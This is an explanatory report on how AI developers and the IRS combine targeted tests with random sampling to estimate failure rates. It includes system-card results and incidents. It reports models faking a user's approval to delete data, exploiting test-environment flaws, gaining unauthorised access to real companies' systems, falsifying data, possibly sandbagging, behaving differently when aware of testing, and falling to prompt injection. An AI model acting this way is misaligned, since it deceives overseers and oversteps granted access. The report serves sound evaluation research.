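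The system card comes closest to giving a reason. After describing the decline in monitorability, OpenAI says its alignment tests make it confident in deploying Astra anyway. OpenAI is judging that better behaviour outweighs weaker oversight, but it gives no measure for trading one against the other. It also says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not specify the limit.

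OpenAI could avoid the problem of weighting because its main claim is comparative. It ran both models through the targeted tests and the simulation, and Astra did better overall in each. Readers don't need the selection probabilities to see that both kinds of evidence favor the same model.

The drawback is that a model can be better than Sol and still not be safe enough. An auditor who found half as many errors as last year would still have to compare this year's errors with the tolerance. OpenAI does not state a tolerance for misaligned behaviour, such as a highest acceptable rate of severity-3 actions.

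OpenAI does use thresholds for dangerous abilities. Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds for giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, so OpenAI treated it as "High" capability. It exceeded none of the four for the next level, "Critical", so OpenAI did not require the stricter treatment. A reader can check whether OpenAI applied these thresholds, which determine the safeguards a model needs, but has no similar way to check the statement that Astra is well enough aligned to release.

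### What Anthropic tested before releasing Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted users.

The broadest test is an automated behavioural audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each, an investigator model receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most written by hand, and probes the new model, Mythos 5.1. The investigator can play the user, invent tools and restart the conversation. Another model then scores the transcript on several dozen measures, including fraud, deception and ignoring instructions. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than its direct predecessor, Mythos 5.

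This is targeted testing on a large scale. The mix of scenarios has no known relation to how often such situations arise, so adding 100 fraud scenarios could raise the average fraud score even if the model did not change. Anthropic therefore says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. It also lists gaps in the audit, including very long tasks, groups of agents, languages other than English and tasks that cannot be completed without breaking the rules.

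Some sessions start from real internal work, and some of these pick up where a model had behaved destructively or recklessly. But Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly, because they can tie the audit too closely to one situation and because one model's transcript is unnatural for another to continue. Anthropic therefore resamples real transcripts to find failures, while OpenAI uses simulation to estimate how common they are.

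A separate set of attacks shows how much a targeted failure rate depends on the attacker. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. One attacker program succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.9% on the same scenarios.

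All the stronger program's successful attacks hit Opus 4.8, an older model that answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a request is flagged as related to hacking. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attempts that it answered itself. The 56.9% figure therefore measures the combined system under a determined attack and is weak evidence about the new model alone. An additional safeguard reduced the figure to 12.8%.

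Anthropic's best evidence about ordinary use comes from automated monitoring of its own staff's work with Fable 5.1, which found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a made-up quotation of the user giving it. The monitored traffic included test transcripts as well as real work, so the percentage does not describe ordinary use alone.

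This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.063% because the units differ. OpenAI counted the final turns of tasks, while Anthropic counted completions, and one task may contain many completions. If a task involved 200 completions and failures were independent, a failure rate of 0.01% per completion would mean that about 2% of tasks contained a failure. The companies also used different monitors and definitions of misbehaviour.

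Anthropic also drew two random samples to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. It examined 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from hacking tests, and found no convincing signs of this. Assuming the grader made no mistakes, these results limit the rate of deliberate underperformance to about 0.6% in the biological and chemical tests and 1% in the hacking tests. Both limits apply only to transcripts from those tests, and the 500 came from a version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests.

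In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in the partner's test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic had not found this behavior in its own tests. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low" risk

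Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". It carries this rating over from its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

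In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic checks whether the new model weakens any of these claims. It acknowledges that it has less evidence from internal use than it had for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. But it considers the broader claims secure because each has several independent supports, and it concludes that the risk is still low.

This shows more of the reasoning than OpenAI's seven points do, because each piece of evidence supports a named claim. The card still doesn't specify how many failures in the behavioural audit, or what rate in internal monitoring, would make a claim fail.

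The rating had been "very low" before August. Anthropic raised it out of caution because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts.

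Sampling a ledger depends partly on having a complete list of entries, and that search's list of transcripts was incomplete. Anthropic later found more transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. It then screened about 481 million transcripts with software. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass, and the search found no further cases as serious. This resembles screening every invoice in a ledger and has the same weakness, because the search can find only cases that the first pass flags.

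Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a very different population, 43 test runs in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of them (21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave a model no opportunity to do this, so the lower rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it has one.

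### Fewer failures but more risk

The incidents affected Anthropic's rating because of what the models did, not because they did it often. A developer that looked only at failure rates could reach the wrong conclusion about risk, as a made-up example shows. Model B fails half as often as model A, but one in 100 of its failures is serious:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures per 100,000 tasks (1 hour of damage each) | 20 | 9.9 |
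| Serious failures per 100,000 tasks (1,000 hours each) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected damage per 100,000 tasks | 20 hours | 109.9 hours |

Model B does more than five times as much damage, but a random sample of 100,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of containing none of its serious failures. Model B would then look twice as safe, so representative sampling alone would usually get the comparison backwards. Targeted tests can show that the serious failure is possible and how bad it could be, but not how often it happens.

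Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged it to be its best-aligned model so far and also the one likely to pose the greatest alignment risk. People give a more capable model harder tasks and wider access, and supervise it less closely, so each failure can do more harm even if the model misbehaves less often.

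Astra's rate of serious flags fell, and so did its combined rate for severity 1 and 2, from 19.5% of simulated tasks to 13.6%. OpenAI can therefore say that Astra did better without deciding how many minor failures equal one serious one. But Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, so a severity-3 action by Astra may do more damage than one by Sol, and the flag counts don't measure that difference. OpenAI's results strongly support the claim that Astra is better aligned, but the claim that it is less risky would need further evidence about severity and safeguards.

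### The critics' case

Neither company states a rule for weighing targeted tests against representative samples. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major system card, thinks this is typical. Anthropic released the next version of its model on 9 November and announced it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's risk assessments "a function of vibes" because the company gathers data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He wants Anthropic to say what result on biological threats would have led to the opposite decision.

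Mowshowitz says most of the decisions made with the method are good, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low. But he objects that gradual improvements may hide the point at which a model becomes dangerous, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. The objection applies equally to OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol.

Applying a numerical threshold also requires judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether AI has at least doubled the speed of its progress. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of a speedup of 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that version 5.2 does not cross its threshold, and he disagrees. In the card for 5.1, Anthropic had argued that it saw no sustained doubling and that the model was not close to replacing its senior researchers.

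Other critics doubt the evidence itself. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines a measure based on the model's internal activity, which indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse. If they behave better, the audit understates the risk. Leaving out the affected transcripts wouldn't solve this, because the remaining scenarios would be those that look least like tests.

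Apollo Research raised a similar doubt about its own results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days. OpenAI published that judgement in the card and, in a clarification of 9 September, told readers to take evaluation awareness into account.

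The criticism Anthropic has answered most directly came from its own model, Mythos 5, which it gave access to internal discussions and asked to review a draft of the alignment assessment for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 found the draft accurate but objected that its list of blind spots did not mention how thinly some rare, serious behaviours were covered. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and that this is an inherent limit of behavioural testing. For those behaviours, Anthropic's "low" rating has to rest on its claims about the model's abilities and the safeguards around it.

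## Tax audits in the United States that combine targeted and random selection

Neither AI developer had a rule for combining targeted tests with random samples. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run targeted and random audits as separate programmes. In 2022, a group that included IRS researchers proposed a single design that could serve both purposes and tested it on real audit results.

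### The two programmes

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes the US tax audit system at the time. *Operational audits* aim to collect unpaid tax. A computer model gives each return a risk score, called DIF, and a higher score makes an audit more likely. These audits usually examine particular issues, not the whole return.

The *National Research Program* (NRP) audits a random sample of returns, selected at different rates for different strata, such as income groups. Its auditors check almost every line of a return. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, which is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. It also uses them to find new kinds of error and to build the DIF score. The IRS did not use results from operational audits for either the score or the estimate of under-reported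 personal income.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS estimated that the tax gap, meaning taxes owed but not paid on time, was $496 billion a year for 2014–2016. It projected a gap of $688 billion for 2021, assuming that people complied at the same rate as before.

### Why targeted results give the wrong national rate

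The raw average from the National Research Program (NRP), the IRS's random audit programme, is misleading because the IRS deliberately over-samples some groups. In 2014, taxpayers with incomes of at least $1 million made up more than a tenth of the NRP's 14,357 audits, though they are a tiny share of all taxpayers. The average correction was $5,024 per audited return. Henderson and colleagues give an average of $1,218 after weighting each group by its share of all taxpayers. Across about 143 million taxpayers, the raw average implies $718 billion in under-reported tax, and the weighted average implies $174 billion.

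Operational audits concentrate on risky returns by design, and they have no comparable weights to correct their average.

Targeted audits can also miss errors that the score doesn't detect. Suppose taxpayers start misusing a new deduction, and a model built on older data gives their returns low scores. Few of these returns will face an operational audit. Operational audits will keep finding familiar errors, so their yield may stay high while the score becomes outdated. If 2% of all returns misuse the deduction, a simple random sample of 4,000 would include about 80 of them, whatever their scores.

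### Weighting each return by its selection probability

An auditor can favour risky returns and still estimate the national total if every return has a known chance of selection. The method is *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each audited return counts for one divided by its selection probability.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 returns and 60 audits:

| Risk score | Returns | Selection probability | Audited | Unpaid tax found | Each return counts as | Estimated total |
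|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 1 | 10 | $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Medium | 90 | 1/3 | 30 | $60,000 | 3 | $180,000 |
| Low | 900 | 1/45 | 20 | $2,000 | 45 | $90,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 60 | $162,000 | | $370,000 |

The estimate is $370 per return. The raw average is $2,700 per audit, more than seven times as much.

A low-risk return has a one-in-45 chance of entering the sample and counts 45 times when it does, so it counts once on average across all possible samples. Every other return also counts once on average, which makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average.

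A single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the $2,000 came from one low-risk return. The estimate would have been $280,000 if the sample had missed that return, and $460,000 if it had included two such returns. One unusual return can change the estimate more when its probability of selection is smaller.

### One design for both jobs

Henderson and colleagues call their method *adaptive bin sampling*. Each year it works as follows:

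1. A statistical model uses about 500 pieces of information from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. The auditor examines the returns with the highest predictions. These are the key items, with a selection probability of 1.
3. The method sorts the residual into strata with similar predicted risk.
4. For each remaining audit, it picks a stratum at random, favouring the riskier ones, and then picks a return from that stratum with equal chances.
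5. The auditor estimates the population average by inverse-probability weighting and retrains the model on the results.

If the auditor makes *m* random picks, a stratum has probability *π* of being chosen at each pick and it contains *N* returns, then each return in it has the selection probability

*p* = *m* × *π* / *N*.

For example, if there are 120 picks and each has a 5% chance of coming from a stratum of 4,000 returns, *p* is 0.0015. Each audited return from that stratum then has a weight of 1/*p*, or about 667.

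One setting controls how strongly the selection favours risky strata. Favouring them more brings in more tax but makes the population estimate less stable. Another setting, the "trim", gives each stratum a minimum chance of selection, which keeps the weights from becoming extremely large.

### What the experiment found

The researchers treated NRP audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the result for every return, including those a method did not select. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from a pool of roughly 11,000, and the researchers repeated the exercise on 20 random subsets of the data. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so every method chose at random for the first two years.

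In the results table, "bias" is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the estimates, both as a percentage of the true population average. An audit counts as "no change" if it finds less than $200.

| Method | Tax found, 2006–2014 | No change | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only, model estimates the rest | $43.6m | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
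| About 10% random, model estimates the rest | $41.3m | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5m | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, favouring precision | $40.5m | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All random | $12.7m | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Both versions of adaptive bin sampling audited the 480 returns with the highest predictions and another 120 picked at random. They found more than three times as much tax as purely random audits did. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions found slightly more, but the difference was within the margin of error.

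The method in the third row is also unbiased. The 4.3% bias in that row comes from its very small random sample, about 60 returns a year. Adaptive bin sampling had twice as many random picks, so a fairer comparison is with a version in which 20% of the audits were random. That version found $38.7 million with a spread of 29.9%, which is less money and a wider spread than the precision-favouring setting.

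Adaptive bin sampling's estimates vary widely, and an estimate for one year could easily be a quarter too high or too low. Counting bias and this variation together, the method's typical error was 26.8% in the precision-favouring setting, compared with 10.5% for the model-based estimate in the second row. Although the model-based estimate is biased, it was usually closer to the true value for a single year.

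Henderson and colleagues nevertheless say that estimates without a guarantee against bias are unacceptable for many public purposes. Their experiment supports this view, because they could measure the 6.1% bias only by already knowing the result for every return. An agency relying on the model would not know whether its own bias was 6% or 60%. But it could estimate the spread from the sample and reduce it by auditing more returns.

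The experiment also simplified the real problem by assuming that every audit costs the same, capping the largest corrections and ignoring how audits affect other taxpayers' honesty. The researchers said the IRS would not use any of their models directly, although it was drawing on the research to improve its selection methods.

### When some returns have no chance of selection

Suppose the auditor in the 1,000-return example skips the low-risk returns and uses all the audits on the other 100. The low-risk returns then have a selection probability of zero. A return's weight is one divided by its selection probability, so no weight can represent them. The estimate falls to $280,000, and nothing in the sample shows that $90,000 is missing. A larger sample of the same 100 returns would not correct the estimate.

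The auditor can limit the conclusion to the 100 returns, make an assumption about the other 900, or give each of those 900 at least a small chance of being selected. The conversations that OpenAI left out of its simulated deployments pose the same problem.

A method can include randomness and still fail in this way. Henderson and colleagues also tested *Thompson sampling*, which adds random variation to the model's predictions and then selects the highest. They used census data for this test, with income in place of unpaid tax. They estimated each person's selection probability by running the selection 1,000 times for each period, and about 75% of the estimates were zero. Some of the true probabilities may have been tiny rather than zero, but the researchers still had no usable weights.

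### What has happened since

The study's data end in 2014, and the random programme has since changed considerably. GAO reports that the NRP sample fell from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, mainly because resources declined. For 2019, the IRS selected 4,000 returns with its old method and another 4,000 with AI models, and it then stopped using the old method.

The new IRS process draws two samples. The first is a stratified random sample of 1,500 returns, which gives every return a chance of selection. The second takes 2,500 of the remaining returns that are more likely to produce a large correction. Like the design of Henderson and colleagues, the process combines broad random selection with selection aimed at high-risk returns. The IRS drew only the first sample for 2020 but resumed the second for 2021.

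IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate less certain. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low to moderate incomes, while the new one has fewer than 500. All else equal, that more than doubles the margin of error for these returns.

To compensate, the IRS is exploring ways to add operational audits to the estimate. This is harder than the 2022 proposal, in which the computer sets every selection probability in advance. In many operational programmes, an official reviews the computer's recommendation and decides whether to audit, so the true probability of selection is hard to know.

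Weighting also cannot correct for errors that auditors miss. The IRS adjusts for these separately using statistical methods, which raises its estimate of under-reported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion. Nearly half of the final estimate therefore comes from errors that no auditor found. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing the causes of these errors.

In 2024, GAO also found that the IRS had not fully documented its new selection models or planned how to evaluate them. GAO reports that work on a process for validating the models was on hold in May 2025 because of other priorities, but the IRS had completed most of the documentation by that August.

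Another watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the models that choose returns for operational audits. Its report, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), found that the IRS could not readily show whether they had improved its audits overall. In a pilot, one model brought in more money per hour of audit work but also led to more audits that ended with no change to the return. The IRS had not decided whether to use that model and still relied on DIF.

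TIGTA recommended using audit results to refine the models. Henderson and colleagues' findings support this, since a model trained only on random audits found $1.3–6.2 million less tax than one also trained on targeted audits. But the IRS can learn little from targeted audits alone about returns the model never selects, so it would still need random audits.

Staff cuts have since reduced how much of both kinds of evidence the IRS can collect. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. The IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that fewer audits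 may leave too little data to train new models or retrain existing ones, for example after a change in tax law.

IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano told lawmakers in 2026 that technology was helping the agency target audits more efficiently, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). A higher yield per audit would support that claim but would not show how much unpaid tax the targeting misses.

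### Using the design in AI audits

An AI auditor with a log of conversations could copy the IRS design almost directly. A classifier would score each conversation for risk. The auditor would review all the highest-scoring conversations and sample the rest with known selection probabilities. Henderson and colleagues propose a similar design for online platforms, whose moderators need to remove the worst posts and estimate how common such posts are.

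The random sample would test the auditor's beliefs about where failures occur. If it turned up several failures among conversations the classifier had rated safe, the auditor would know to revise those beliefs and target new tests at such conversations. A small sample can reveal only large mistakes in the auditor's beliefs.

Unpredictable selection can also encourage compliance. Henderson and colleagues note that taxpayers who know they will never face an audit may stop complying. An AI developer who knows which uses an auditor will test could likewise improve the system for those uses and neglect the others.

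Random checks are also easier to justify for AI systems than for taxpayers. More than half of the purely random tax audits in the experiment found nothing to correct, and each of those would have burdened a taxpayer who had done little or nothing wrong. Testing a model on harmless requests takes computing and grading time, although reviewing real conversations raises privacy concerns.

The main difference from AI audits is that the IRS has a list of every return filed for a given year, so it can score each one and assign it a selection probability before the audits begin. An AI auditor can do this only for past conversations. An attack that nobody has tried yet has no selection probability, so no sampling weight can account for it. The IRS has a smaller version of this problem with people who never file a return, and it has to estimate their unpaid tax separately.

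## Risk-weighted sampling in tests of language models

Henderson and colleagues proposed a design for the IRS that uses one set of audits both to catch errors and to estimate how common they are. Software engineers weighed the same two aims long before language models existed.

### Tests that hunt for faults and tests that mirror use

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing a program. In *debug testing*, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to make the program fail, so that programmers can fix the faults. In *operational testing*, the tester draws inputs at random, with the same frequencies as in real use, and waits for failures. In AI audits, these correspond to targeted testing and representative sampling.

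The failure rate in an operational test estimates the failure rate in use, but the rate in a debug test has "no necessary relation" to it. Debug testing can make a program more reliable without showing how reliable it has become.

Finding more failures doesn't always improve a program more. In one example from Frankl and colleagues, a program fails in 1.5% of uses. One large group of inputs accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and five small groups account for 0.1 points each. To reach the target failure rate of 1% or less, the programmers must fix either the large group or all five small ones. Two testers run six tests each. The debug tester aims one test at each group, with a 50% chance of hitting each small group and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The operational tester draws all six inputs at random.

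The debug tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9% for the operational tester. But the operational tester is slightly more likely to reach the target (5.8% compared with 4.1%), because any of the six random tests might hit the large group.

The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another example, debug testing is good at finding the most common fault but almost never finds the 19 rarer ones. After 400 tests and the resulting fixes, the program fails in an average of 0.226% of uses with debug testing, compared with 0.250% with operational testing. After 10,000 tests, operational testing gives a much lower average rate, 0.07% compared with 0.19%.

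These examples assume that testers notice every failure and that a fix never causes new ones. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because retraining a language model may break something that used to work. The examples also rank faults only by how often they cause failures, not by how much harm each failure does.

When failures are extremely rare, operational testing hardly ever finds one, so debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement.

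Risk-weighted sampling lets a tester look for faults while still choosing inputs at random, from a distribution that favours likely failures. If the tester knows how strongly the distribution favours each input, an auditor can estimate the failure rate in use from the results.

### The stratified estimator

Suppose an auditor has a log of past uses and sorts them into strata by risk. The auditor draws a random sample from each stratum and combines the results with the *stratified estimator*:

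*p̂* = Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*) × (*s*ₕ/*n*ₕ).

Here *p̂* is the estimated prevalence of failures, and the sum runs over the strata *h*. Stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ of the *N* uses in the log, of which *n*ₕ were tested and *s*ₕ failed the test. The formula weights each stratum's failure rate by its share of use. This is a simple case of the inverse-probability weighting used for tax returns, because every use in stratum *h* has the same selection probability, *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ.

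The estimate is right on average for any set of strata and any division of the tests, as long as every stratum gets at least one. How far a single estimate is likely to miss does depend on the division. If the samples are small compared with the strata, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ (*N*ₕ/*N*)² × *σ*ₕ²/*n*ₕ ), where *σ*ₕ = √( *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) ).

In stratum *h*, *p*ₕ is the true failure rate and *σ*ₕ is the standard deviation of the results. *σ*ₕ is zero if every use passes and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half fail.

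*Neyman allocation*, which bears the name of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the division that makes the standard error as small as possible:

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*σ*ₕ / Σ *N*ₖ*σ*ₖ.

Here *n* is the total number of tests, and the sum in the denominator covers all the strata, indexed by *k*. A stratum gets more tests if it is larger or if its results vary more.

### Dividing 2,000 tests

Suppose a classifier labels 2% of a system's traffic as risky. The system fails on 5% of the risky traffic and 0.05% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.149%. The auditor can run at most 2,000 tests.

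| How the auditor divides the tests | Risky tests | Ordinary tests | Expected failures found | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | about 40 | about 1,960 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Strata in proportion to traffic | 40 | 1,960 | 3 | 0.085 |
| Neyman allocation | 332 | 1,668 | 17 | 0.059 |
| Equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.071 |
| Nearly all risky | 1,800 | 200 | 90 | 0.155 |

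Plain random sampling would need about 4,300 tests to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Nearly all the gain comes from testing the risky stratum at more than eight times its share of traffic, since dividing the traffic into strata adds almost no precision by itself (second row).

Even so, 83% of the tests go to the low-risk part. Results vary much less there, but it is 49 times as large as the high-risk part and contains about a third of all failures. Because it is so large, any error in its estimated failure rate changes the overall estimate by almost the same amount.

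An auditor who wants examples of failures would choose the allocation in the last row, which finds 30 times as many as random sampling does but gives a much worse estimate of the overall failure rate. When more than about 1,340 of the 2,000 tests go to risky traffic, the estimate is less precise than one from plain random sampling.

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates that the audit is meant to measure, so the auditor has to guess them. A rough guess is often good enough. If the auditor thought ordinary traffic failed only 0.005% of the time, a tenth of the true rate, the formula would assign 772 tests to the risky stratum, and the standard error would rise only from 0.059 to 0.064 points.

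Rare failures cause a different difficulty, because there is a 43% chance that none of the 1,668 ordinary tests fails. Putting an observed rate of zero into the standard error formula would then make the ordinary stratum look perfectly safe and the result look far too certain. The zero-failure bound reflects the uncertainty better. Under it, ordinary traffic could still add as much as about 0.18 percentage points to the overall failure rate, which is more than the system's true overall rate.

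### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Three studies from 2026 tested designs like these on data where the researchers already knew every correct answer, so they could compare each estimate with the true error rate.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated earlier research on image classifiers, this time with 17 language models trained to classify computer code. The models had to recognise pieces of code that do the same thing, spot security flaws, or find code that its developers had admitted needed improvement. The test sets for these tasks contained 415,416, 2,732 and 1,255 cases, respectively.

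The researchers compared 13 ways of selecting cases. One was simple random sampling, and each of the other 12 used one of seven risk scores. In the main results, each method selected 200 cases, and the researchers repeated every combination 30 times.

One score was the model's confidence in its own answer. Another, called DSA, measures how unusual a case looks to the model. It compares the distance to the nearest training example with the same answer and the distance to the nearest one with a different answer. The following results are for code that does the same thing:

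| Method and risk score | Failures found in 200 cases | Typical error of the estimate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 41 | 2.5 |
| RHC sampling, DSA | 97 | 9.4 |
| K-center strata, DSA | 40 | 2.1 |
| Neyman allocation, DSA | 40 | 1.9 |
| Neyman allocation, confidence | 51 | 4.7 |

RHC sampling gives each case a chance of selection that rises with its risk score. It found more than twice as many failures as random sampling, but its estimates were almost four times as far off. The k-center method divides the cases into strata that cover the whole range of scores and samples at random within each. It was one of the two most accurate methods across all the tasks and sample sizes, and it found about as many failures as random sampling.

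An auditor who wants both to find failures and to estimate how common they are would therefore have to compromise or run two tests. A method's success at finding failures is a poor reason to trust its estimate of their frequency.

The choice of risk score mattered as much as the choice of method. Neyman allocation was more accurate than random sampling on all three tasks when it used DSA, but less accurate on all three when it used confidence. This may be because models can be confidently wrong, in which case stratifying by confidence puts many failures in a stratum that gets few tests.

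These models were wrong in 1–58% of cases, so most of the failures were not rare. The results are better evidence about measuring ordinary accuracy than about measuring dangerous failures that occur once in 10,000 uses.

### How much a risk score can save

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the variation in each stratum without grading any of the tested model's answers. A smaller, cheaper model first answers every question ten times. If its answers mostly agree, the question is probably easy for the larger model too.

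The researchers put the questions on which all ten answers agree in one stratum and divide the rest into four more by how much the answers differ. They then draw questions at random from each stratum, grade the larger model's answers, and apply the stratified estimator. The number of questions drawn from stratum *h* is proportional to

*N*ₕ × ( √( *c*ₕ(1 − *c*ₕ) ) + 0.75 ),

where *c*ₕ is the average share of the cheap model's ten answers that agree with its most common answer. The square root stands in for *σ*ₕ, which nobody knows in advance.

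The added 0.75 limits how much sampling rates can differ between strata. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the bracket always lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, the method never samples one stratum at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, even if the cheap model badly mispredicts which questions are hard.

On four benchmarks of 198 to 12,032 questions, the method needed 15–28% fewer graded answers than random sampling for the same precision (22.9% on average). On one benchmark, 144 graded answers gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones.

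Better guesses would not have helped much. In a detailed test on that benchmark, the method's average squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's. Neyman allocation using the true variation in each stratum, which no real auditor could know, would have lowered this only to 82.8%. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size gave 91.4%.

The savings can be much larger when failures are rare and the score identifies them well. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) studied six classifiers of images or tables of data, none of them a language model. They consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring, because estimating the variation in each stratum would require many checked answers. Their method allocates tests to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, it is more likely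 to select cases with high risk scores, and it then weights the results to correct for this.

They measured efficiency by dividing random sampling's average squared error by that of their method. An efficiency of 9 means that random sampling would need roughly nine times as many checked answers to be equally precise.

| Classifier | Error rate | Answers checked | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 9.0 |
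| Private business data | 0.44% | 500 | 6.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.7 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.4 |

The gains are largest for the two classifiers with the lowest error rates. These results are for selected settings, including how strongly the method favours high scores. An auditor would have to choose the settings without knowing the true error rate, so the gains in a real audit might be smaller.

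### When a poor risk score does harm

In the same study, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also tried selecting cases from the breast cancer data by risk score alone, without strata. The efficiency was 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, although the difference was within the margin of error. Adding strata raised it to 1.65. In one test on another set of handwritten digits, however, adding strata reduced the efficiency from 3.4 to 2.2.

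A poor score does the most harm when each case has its own weight, because a single failure that had a tiny selection probability can then change the estimate substantially, as with the tax returns.

Liu and colleagues met this problem when they adapted an earlier method that weights each question separately. It did no better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks, even with a better measure of uncertainty. The smaller model sometimes assigned high confidence to its answer when the larger model did not, and the few such questions that were sampled dominated the estimate. Stratified sampling gives every question in a group the same weight, so one inaccurate score affects the estimate less.

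In the example with 2,000 tests, even a risk score that didn't predict failure would reduce precision only slightly. If the 2% of traffic labelled risky failed as often as the rest, testing 332 risky cases and 1,668 others would give a standard error of 0.093 percentage points, compared with 0.086 for plain random sampling. Splitting the tests equally between the two groups would be much worse, with a standard error of 0.120.

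Risk weighting is worth using when failures are rare and cluster in a small part of the traffic, and the auditor has evidence that the risk score can identify that part. Without such evidence, the auditor should shift only a moderate share of the tests to high-scoring cases. If failures are common or scattered, plain random sampling is about as good and easier to explain.

### Why a red team's success rate cannot be reweighted

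All these methods start from a defined population, such as a log or a benchmark, and give every item in it a known selection probability above zero. To convert any test result into a failure rate in use, the auditor needs the weight

share of real use ÷ selection probability.

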